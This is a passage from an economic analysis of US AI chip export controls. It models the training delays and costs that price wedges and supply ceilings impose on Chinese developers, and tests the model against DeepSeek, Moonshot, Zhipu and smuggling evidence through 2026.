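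2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

The formula reproduces his figures.

| Year | Penalty from the formula | Scharre's penalty | Frontier run | Same run on 2020 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.9 | about 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | 3.7 | nearly 4 | $280 million | about $1 billion |
| 2025 | 5.2 | 5 | $650 million | over $3 billion |
| 2027 | 10.1 | about 10 | $3.6 billion | about $36 billion (implied) |

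Scharre's chart captions give 2022 as the year the denied buyer's hardware stops improving, but his numbers match only a 2020 start. A 2022 start would give a penalty of 5.2 in 2027. The doubling time is uncertain too. Scharre quotes a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. With a 2020 start, the 2027 penalty is about 21 at the short end of that interval and about 5 at the long end.

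Scharre concludes that denied buyers will be able to match frontier models two to three years later. The delay comes from a second assumption, that algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every 8.4 months. If the denied buyer waits until the model costs it no more than the permitted buyer paid, offsetting a tenfold penalty takes 3.3 halvings, or 28 months. Because the penalty doubles every 25.2 months, three times as long as the compute requirement takes to halve, the delay is always one-third of the time since 2020. It reaches two years for a frontier model of 2026 and three years for one of 2029.

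This estimate of the delay assumes that the denied buyer has only the budget its rival had years earlier. Scharre estimates that spending on frontier runs doubles every 9.7 months. If the denied buyer's budget also grows at that rate, it matches the 2027 frontier model after 15 months instead of 28.

Two of Scharre's examples seem to overstate how far costs fall. He says a denied buyer would need over $10 billion to match a 2026 frontier model immediately, but that algorithmic progress alone would cut this to around $50 million by 2030. He also says the cost of a 2028 model would fall from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032. Halving every 8.4 months reduces a cost by a factor of about 52 in four years, which gives roughly $200 million and $2.3 billion, respectively. His lower figures appear if chips also improve at the usual rate, but his model assumes the denied buyer's chips can't improve.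 The two-to-three-year delay doesn't depend on these examples.

Scharre presented the projection as an upper bound on cost if the controls work perfectly, not as a forecast, because better Chinese chips would narrow the penalty. He also warned that it leaves out the engineering difficulty of using many old chips together, and that it holds only if algorithmic advances remain widely available, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their best models.

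### Older chips and electricity

*AI Chips* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had earlier estimated that using older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much overall as using the newest ones, but for a different reason. It argued that older chips have larger, slower transistors that use much more power, and that the resulting energy bills would make leading AI systems virtually impossible to develop without the newest chips.

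Khan and Mann's estimates of manufacturing costs help explain why they stressed electricity. According to CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, their model put the cost of a large chip at $233 on TSMC's 7-nanometre process and $238 on its newer 5-nanometre one. Because these costs are so close, most of the saving from the newer process has to come from lower running costs.

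Buyers in 2026 pay tens of thousands of dollars for a card, so the purchase price matters far more than the power bill. About seven A100 servers match one B300 server in 16-bit arithmetic. If each uses half as much electricity as the B300 server, the seven together add about $26,000 a year to the power bill, or 13 percent of the B300 server's yearly cost of $196,500. Khan and Mann's tenfold penalty may hold for much older chips, but it is a poor value of m for a buyer two or three generations behind.

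### The projection against newer data

Scharre's growth rates came from Epoch AI's research up to 2023. Epoch AI has since found faster growth in all three.

| Quantity | Doubling time, CNAS | Doubling time, Epoch AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 2.1 years | 1.7 years (range 1.4–2.3) |
| Compute in frontier runs | 7.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Cost of frontier runs | 9.7 months | 6.6 months |

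The changes partly offset one another because better chips widen the wedge faster, while faster growth in runs shortens the time needed to make up a given shortfall. For a buyer with frozen hardware and ε = 1, the delay grows by 4.6 months a year at the older rates and 4.0 at the newer ones.

Real prices suggest that Scharre's penalty was too high in its early years. In Epoch AI's data for early 2023, the H100 delivered only 1.3 times as much peak performance per dollar as the A100, while Scharre's formula implies 2.7 times for that year. By the end of 2025 the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks, offered 3.6 times as much per dollar as the A100 had in late 2023, or about 2.3 times in 16-bit arithmetic. If the 3.6-fold gap grows by 49 percent a year, it will reach 5.3 at the end of 2026 and 8 at the end of 2027, still below Scharre's tenfold penalty.

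In 2025, a buyer limited to legal Nvidia chips was worse off than the buyer in Scharre's scenario, whose chips stop improving. The H20 offered half as much peak performance per dollar as the five-year-old A100, and a seventh as much as the GB300. Scharre's upper bound was too low because he assumed that controls would stop progress, but the 2023 rules made the best legal chip worse.

The older forecasts also show the risk of extending any growth rate very far. Scharre recounts that in 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET extended a doubling time of 3.4 months and found that training costs would exceed US GDP by May 2027 at the latest. They concluded that such growth could not last, and it had already slowed.

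### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more than estimates of chip progress, and the delay in Scharre's model depends heavily on which algorithmic estimate is used. The table shows how long algorithmic progress alone would take to offset a tenfold penalty.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to offset a tenfold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
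| CNAS assumption | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 months |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) is the published form of the research that Scharre relied on. It used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. The 90 percent confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, which would put the time to offset a tenfold penalty between seven months and six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put different tests on a common scale and found faster progress that was still broadly consistent with earlier work.

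The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds the training data and the size of the model fixed, so its estimate of 1.6 leaves out gains from better data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the compute needed for an already achieved level of capability falls, and includes the further training that developers do after the main run. A buyer denied chips is trying to catch up in this way, but the paper fits its trend to the models that used compute most efficiently, and a typical developer probably can't improve at that rate.

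According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The high estimates fit this gap more easily, but leaky controls could also explain why it is so short.

### What the formula leaves out

The delay formula treats a training run as a single purchase at one price, but developers have other ways to use a limited supply of compute, and some of them shorten the delay considerably.

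**Longer runs.** A developer with half as much computing power can run its cluster for twice as long. A run that would have taken three months then finishes three months late, compared with 5.2 months in the formula at m = 2 and ε = 1. With a quarter of the power, it finishes nine months late, compared with 10.3. Long runs are already common. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, more chips for 40 percent and better chips for about 27 percent. However, the cluster can do nothing else during the extra months, and rivals may improve on the model's algorithms before the run finishes.

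**Fewer experiments.** The final run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute, so a developer can keep it at full size by cutting other research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines Epoch AI's database of models with company disclosures. It estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3 percent of Zhipu's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's. The last columns below assume that the research budget stays fixed in dollars and the final run stays at full size.

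| Split of research compute | Final runs | Cut in other research at m = 2 | Cut at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 55% | 83% |
| Zhipu | 12.3% | 57% | 86% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 65% | 97% |

The largest run is then not delayed, but the developer's later models are worse because it learns which ideas work at scale by running experiments. At m = 4, a company with MiniMax's split would have almost nothing left for experiments.

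MiniMax's share is uncertain because it falls to 12.2 percent without the company's video models, and because Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and utilisation rates to convert FLOPs into dollars. They expected companies behind the frontier to spend a smaller share on experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax matches that expectation but Zhipu doesn't, so Chinese developers apparently still have to do their own research even when they follow others.

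**Limits on parallel chips.** The formula assumes that two half-speed chips can do the work of one full-speed chip. CSET's *AI and Compute* listed "traffic jams across many processors" among the reasons that growth in compute would slow. At the failure rates Meta recorded on large clusters, replacing each strong chip with three weak ones would add 1.4 months to the delay at ε = 1 with the best recovery method and 5.8 months with the ordinary method.

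A hard limit on cluster size has a larger effect because growth then has to come from better chips and longer runs. On the split that IAPS cites, a g of 5 falls to 2.6, and the delay at m = 2 and ε = 1 rises from 5.2 months to 8.6. If the buyer can't get better chips either, growth comes only from longer runs, and the delay is almost 16 months.

**Algorithms that leak, or don't.** A developer needs a capable model more than a run of a particular size. If algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor A each year, the denied buyer's algorithms are L years out of date, and some advantage of its own lets it use x times less compute than its rivals, the delay in reaching a given capability is

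T = (ε × ln m + L × ln A − ln x) / (ln g + ln A)

Such an advantage could come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation and other methods could make up for having a tenth of the compute, roughly the position of several Chinese developers. With a tenfold shortfall (ε × ln m = 2.3), g = 5 and A = 3, the delays are as follows.

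| Assumption | Delay in capability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms spread at once, no distillation | 10 months |
| Algorithms arrive a year late | 15 months |
| Algorithms spread at once, distillation saves two-thirds of compute | 5 months |

Epoch AI judges that distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it, but the evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94 percent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97 percent, and 59 percent on harder science questions, against R1's 72 percent. Developers of frontier models can also keep their best models to themselves, so that others cannot distil them.

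Copying ideas helps the denied buyer less, because American laboratories copy too and can pay more for researchers. Even a developer that learns a new method on the day its rival releases a model needs perhaps three months for its own training run, and the rival keeps advancing in the meantime. So L can't be much below three months for methods that developers keep secret until release.

### Three scenarios for late 2026

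The scenarios below use the price and elasticity estimates from earlier sections, with g = 5 throughout. They measure the delay to a run of a given size and leave out distillation, longer runs and cuts to experiments.

| Scenario | Inputs | Delay | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access continues | m = 1.2, ε = 0.5, wedge constant | 0.7 months | +10% |
| A rich company turns to the grey market | m = 4, ε = 0.5, wedge grows 20% a year | 5.5 months | +100% |
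| Sellers ration chips | Buyer gets 35% of the compute it wants, at m = 2.5 | 7.8 months | −12.5% |

In the first scenario, BIS grants licences for most Chinese tenants or doesn't enforce its November rule, and the controls delay training by less than a month. If H200 sales resumed, the delay would be between 1.5 and 2.4 months at ε = 0.5. The lower figure uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that an H200 cluster costs about 50 percent more than an American one for training, and the higher figure uses the m of 1.9 calculated earlier from server prices.

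In the second scenario, a company such as Tencent loses its rented chips but can still buy smuggled servers. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters.

| Input | Range | Delay | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity (ε) | 0.3 to 1 | 3.2 to 11.7 months | +164% to 0% |
| Yearly growth in runs (g) | 5 to 2.5 | 5.5 to 10.1 months | +100% |
| Price multiplier (m) | 2.5 to 5 | 3.6 to 6.4 months | +58% to +124% |
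| Yearly growth in the wedge (w) | 1 to 1.49 | 5.2 to 5.9 months | +100% |

The elasticity affects the estimate most but has the least direct evidence of any input. One good observation of how a developer changed its training plans after a price rise would improve the estimate much more than halving the uncertainty about smuggled-server prices. The growth of the wedge barely affects the delay today but matters more each year. After three years, the delay is 5.2 months if the wedge stays constant and 11 months if it grows by 49 percent a year.

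In the third scenario, the elasticity doesn't affect the delay, because the buyer would pay more but can't find chips. If buyers can get only 35 percent of the chips they want, the delay is ln(1/0.35) / ln g. Their spending falls even though each chip costs 2.5 times the American price. The 35 percent is based on the H200. In January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to the Institute for Progress. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the true shortfall may have been smaller.

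The delay under rationing also depends on how fast supply grows. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total compute to grow 1.9-fold a year. If the developer's compute grows at that rate, it needs 19 months to reach today's frontier run instead of 7.8, and the gap lengthens by almost 18 months every year as long as American runs keep growing fivefold a year. Beijing could shorten the delay for one laboratory by giving it other companies' chips. Raising that laboratory's share from 35 to 70 percent of what it wants would cut the initial delay from 7.8 months to 2.7, if its supply kept growing fivefold a year.

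## Testing the model against events since 2022

The formula gives a delay of between a few weeks and a year and a half, depending mostly on whether Chinese developers can get more compute by paying more. Events since 2022 provide some evidence on that, because a price wedge and a quantity ceiling should affect training runs differently.

| What to observe | Under a price wedge | Under a quantity ceiling |
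|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest runs | Smaller, but growing as fast as American runs if m is constant | Grows only as fast as the chip supply |
| Spending on compute | Rises if ε is below 1 | Levels off, with orders unfilled |
| Release dates | One late model, then the usual interval | Longer intervals for as long as supply grows slowly |
| Efficiency work | More of it | More of it, even where chips look cheap |

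Release dates most clearly distinguish a single price rise from slower growth in compute. Suppose a developer releases a flagship model every six months and wants to keep pace with American training runs, which grow fivefold a year. Each model then needs 2.2 times as much compute as the last. A single price rise delays one model, after which the developer's growing budget restores the six-month interval. But if the developer's compute grows only 1.9-fold a year, as IFP forecast for China, every interval lengthens to 15 months.

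Smuggling is a more useful test than efficiency work, which both models predict. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites reporting by the technology news site The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Chinese companies could buy the H800, at an m of 1.1 to 1.2. The October 2023 rule left the H20 as the best legal chip, with an m of two to three for training. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s had begun by early 2024. Buyers turned to smugglers when the legal price of a usable FLOP rose, as a price model predicts.

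### DeepSeek on the H800

DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The run used 2,048 chips, so it took about 57 days. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems. Nvidia then lost about $600 billion of its market value in a day, partly because investors took the $5.6 million to be the cost of building a frontier model.

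The figure covers only the final run, as DeepSeek's paper states, and leaves out earlier experiments and the chips that serve users. If V3's final run took 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax, DeepSeek's research compute cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at the same rental price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That sum covers hardware the two companies use for years and for many purposes, so it is not an estimate of V3's cost.

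DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence about the effect of strict controls, because the rule in force when Nvidia sold the H800 imposed a price wedge of only 10 to 20 percent. On a $5.6 million run, that is less than $1 million. Even a start-up with fixed funding (ε = 1) would have been delayed by only 0.7 to 1.4 months.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, described a much larger penalty, saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100, but the H800's slower links can't account for a penalty that large. Liang may have been including differences in algorithms and data. In July 2024, after H800 sales had ended, he also said that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." That describes a ceiling on how much compute companies could buy.

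Commentators disagree about what DeepSeek's success implies for the controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency techniques that Chinese developers have published. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues instead that V3 exposed gaps in the early rules but didn't show that controls cannot work. Officials understood the H800 problem within a month or two of the 2022 rule but didn't fix it until October 2023.

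CSIS makes a good case that the controls did not create DeepSeek's efficiency. American developers pursue efficiency too, DeepSeek's gains were in line with the existing trend, and High-Flyer was working intensively on computing efficiency before the controls began. But the controls do seem to have affected which techniques DeepSeek chose. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of V3's design features are ideal for chips with slow links. DeepSeek therefore bore part of the wedge as engineers' time, which the $5.6 million does not include.

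RAND argues that DeepSeek would have struggled if limited to H20s, which do 6.7 times less arithmetic per second than the H100. It would have needed about 13,700 of them to match its 2,048 H800s. At the H20's cost multiplier of two to three, the final run would have cost roughly $10 million to $15 million, which is hardly prohibitive. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, attributes 30,000 H20s to DeepSeek and High-Flyer. A ban on the H800 would therefore have made V3 harder to build but probably not impossible.

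R1 provides better evidence of a ceiling, though a brief one. DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users when demand surged. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is far more likely. DeepSeek later reopened sign-ups, probably after buying or renting more chips, so the shortage apparently eased within weeks. (Some Chinese media also claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on banned H100s, in which case R1 says little about what a developer can do with H800s.)

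### Whack-a-Chip and the H20

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) is the best-known early argument that software can defeat the controls. It examines Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent published in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. Using Tencent's code, the paper identifies techniques for getting more out of the chips, such as 16-bit arithmetic and software that splits a model's working data across many machines. It concludes that rules based on hardware thresholds are unreliable, because better software lets developers train strong models on the chips that remain legal.

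The paper includes no training experiments, so it shows that a company can train a large model on H20s but not how many chips or months it takes. Its analysis of the code narrowed the hardware to a few recent Nvidia data-centre chips, and only Tencent's documentation identified them as H20s. Tencent had an interest in naming a legal chip, although it also reported using A100s and H100s for other models.

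Gupta and colleagues also say that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is 15 percent of the H100's. If three-quarters were right for training, the H20's m against the H200 would be 0.6 instead of 3.1, and Chinese companies would have had little reason to smuggle H100s in 2024. Developers with H100s can use the same techniques, so the techniques need not change m.

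### A six-month gap and a sixteenfold difference in compute

By late 2026 Chinese models were about six to seven months behind American ones, though China had far less compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the delay at six and a half months and the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to 1. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

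Other measures differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation for investors, reports that the best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7 percent in March on Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. It also mentions a joint American and British assessment which found that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was well behind the newest American models at cyber tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Chinese models may be closer to American ones in pleasing users than in the hardest technical work. These scores can't be converted into a lag in months.

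The delay formula does well here. If runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms cut the compute a model needs threefold a year, a sixteenfold shortfall gives

T = ln 16 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.02 years

or about 12 months. IFP's own analysis, as Heffernan reports it, gives 13 months without distillation and finds that distillation recovers about half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar 13 to 14 months for a China that could not follow American developers closely. For the formula to give the observed six and a half months, distillation and other copying would have to cut China's compute needs by a factor of 3.7, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that distillation narrows the gap several-fold. The agreement is less impressive if these groups used similar growth rates.

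Part of the sixteenfold difference in compute comes from American companies' higher spending. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and China's four main ones about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5. If the American companies have 16 times the compute for 7.5 times the money, the Chinese companies pay about 2.1 times as much per unit. This independent check on m falls within the range of the earlier estimates.

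This check is rough because compute accumulates over several years, while the spending is for one year and includes buildings and power equipment. The ratio also depends on which data are used. For example, private investment in AI companies was 23 times higher in the United States than in China in 2025, which would imply an m of 0.7, though the investment figure leaves out most Chinese state money.

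On the 2.1 estimate, the higher price accounts for about three of the formula's 12 months, and lower spending for the other nine. Counting only those three months understates the effect of the controls if Chinese companies spent less because they could not get chips. There is little sign of this before late 2026. Heffernan cites estimates that capital spending by China's large cloud companies was growing by more than 80 percent a year, slightly faster than that of their American counterparts.

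The controls may have limited the use of Chinese models more than their quality. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (July 2025) took this view, partly because of DeepSeek's trouble serving R1. It also cited media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle, many in badly run state-owned data centres. If so, part of the shortage came from poor management, which neither a wedge nor a ceiling describes.

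### Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models

In November 2026 Will DePue of Unemployment Labs published technical evidence that several Chinese developers had used banned chips. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start as random values that depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of these starting values survive training. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of settings for any that would reproduce the traces in published models.

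Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match chips of the Blackwell generation. Earlier models from these developers match the older Hopper generation. The method agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware was public. Each of the six matches was far stronger than chance would produce, even given the size of the search.

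The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting values, and we can only infer that the same chips did the training. It also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Other evidence makes the inference more plausible. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers dismantled Blackwell servers in other countries and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an American official says the chips are probably in Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that the White House's Michael Kratsios claimed Moonshot had bought GB300 servers and used others in Thailand.

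If Blackwells did train these models, the controls mainly raised the price of access rather than preventing it. The premium was small when the developers were probably obtaining the chips. Smuggled servers had an m of about 1.3 in mid-2025 and 1.1 at the end of the year, and rented ones cost about the same. Sanders, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that even with smuggling the controls impose "a large differential cost", which was a fair description of late 2026 but not of late 2025.

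Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. At its price of $70,000 a chip, which is close to what Americans paid for B300s, that cluster would cost $140 million to $210 million. At the grey-market price of December 2026, the same number of B300s would cost between $750 million and $1.1 billion.

The study's estimates of run size fit a price model less well. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released 16 months after V3, needed an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 GB200-class chips for two to three months. Each chip has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H800, so the run was about 3.5 times as large as V3's. American runs, if they grew fivefold a year, would have become 8.5 times as large over the same period. A wedge of 10 to 30 percent can't explain this shortfall, so DeepSeek was probably short of chips or money, or chose to rely on better algorithms. But the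 estimate for V4-Pro ranges from 750 to 6,000 chips, and at the upper end DeepSeek's runs grew about as fast as American ones.

Access was also uneven. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips, although Alibaba and Tencent are much richer than Moonshot. If price alone governed the market, the richest buyers should have been among the first to switch. Large companies have more to lose from American sanctions, so the effective price of the same smuggled chip may have been higher for them. They may also have owned enough Hopper chips already.

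### The November 2026 rule as an experiment

Moonshot is a good test case for the American rule on rented compute because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, six months apart. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, cites a person with knowledge of the company who said this interval could stretch to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost its overseas compute entirely. The next flagship, K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of in January.

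The formula can give a delay of that length. The table assumes that Moonshot was renting at an m of 1.1 and that its runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year.

| Replacement for rented chips | Price relative to renting | Delay at ε = 0.5 | Delay at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends (m = 2.5) | 2.3 times | 3.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Smuggled B300s (m = 4) | 3.6 times | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |

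A higher price and a ceiling on supply explain the six-month delay that Moonshot fears equally well. A start-up with fixed funding has an ε of 1, so the extra cost of switching to Ascends would delay K4 by almost exactly six months. The delay would also be six months if Moonshot could get only 45 percent of the compute it wanted and that supply then grew fivefold a year. The same person said that computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, which points to a ceiling. Moonshot's reported search for capacity in Europe also points to one, since the company would not need to look so far away if it could simply pay more at home.

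Moonshot's later models should help settle the question. If the rule only raised Moonshot's costs, K5 should come about six months after K4. If the company's compute is growing at the 1.9-fold rate that IFP forecast, K5 should take more than a year.

The Information also reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At rates between $2.80 and $7.72 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 2,200 to 6,100 chips for a year, so the cancelled cluster could have been at least as large as the one that trained K3. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of surplus computing capacity in the region. One would expect both idle chips abroad and a shortage in Beijing if the rule is blocking deals that both sides would otherwise accept.

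Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a less convincing example. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. The model was already late when the rule took effect on 19 November, and existing landlords had until February to get licences, so the rule can't have caused the first delay. One person told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The rule might explain only the further delay, from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. At ε = 1, a three-month delay corresponds to a price rise of about 50 percent.

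Moonshot's expected delay is about twice as long as Zhipu's, which fits Moonshot's greater reliance on overseas chips. But KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) (German for "GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will probably come later") points out that these are forecasts by a few anonymous people. By early December, neither company had missed a date because of the rule.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on the record that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedules of Tencent's next models, CNA reports. He said that everyone would have less advanced compute to work with, but he did not say that it would cost more, and he gave no dates. His description and Tencent's plans to spend less in 2027 both suggest a ceiling on compute.

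### Other explanations for the same events

The crackdown on distillation is the most serious confounder, because it happened at almost the same time as the rule. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had detected nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance, but a person familiar with the company says that safeguards have slowed its work and that it now distils models from Google and Meta instead. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts thought this was not the only reason for China's progress (Osmonbekov 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

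Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to VOA a way to separate the effects of distillation safeguards from those of compute limits. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining, so the safeguards should first delay updates to existing models. Compute limits should delay new flagships. Tom's Hardware's estimate that the gap could widen to nine months depends largely on distillation, so it should not count as evidence for the chip rule. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) emphasises that Chinese capabilities combine what China can do alone with what it gets from the United States, including smuggled compute. A change in the gap could come from either.

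Stockpiles hide the effects of controls at first and may make them look larger later. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first rule, and Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the following year, while the H800 was legal. Chips from that period reach the end of a four-year life in 2026 and 2027, so some Chinese developers would have needed to replace many chips at about this time even if Washington had not changed the rules.

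Growing demand has a similar effect. Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve K3 and put subscribers on a waiting list, so it had to choose between using compute to serve customers and using it for training. A developer this short of compute may release its next model late because demand for its last one was high.

China's import restrictions also account for part of the shortage. If China admitted the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong, they would replace about half of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. If K4 is a year late while those chips are still in storage, the US rule will be only one of the causes.

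Finally, Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate the harm. They can blame a late model on Washington, and complaints about chips may help them win subsidies at home or looser rules abroad. In CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tencent cloud executive Wang Qi calls limited computing resources the most severe problem and warns that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in the short term. That was in May 2025, when smugglers were already bringing Blackwells into China. But companies also have reasons to understate their dependence on banned chips. DeepSeek could not have admitted to using H100s without confessing to an illegal purchase. American officials, for their part, gain from showing that controls matter. The smuggling that followed the H20 and the scrapped Indonesian lease are better evidence than any of these statements, because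 they show what buyers did with their money.
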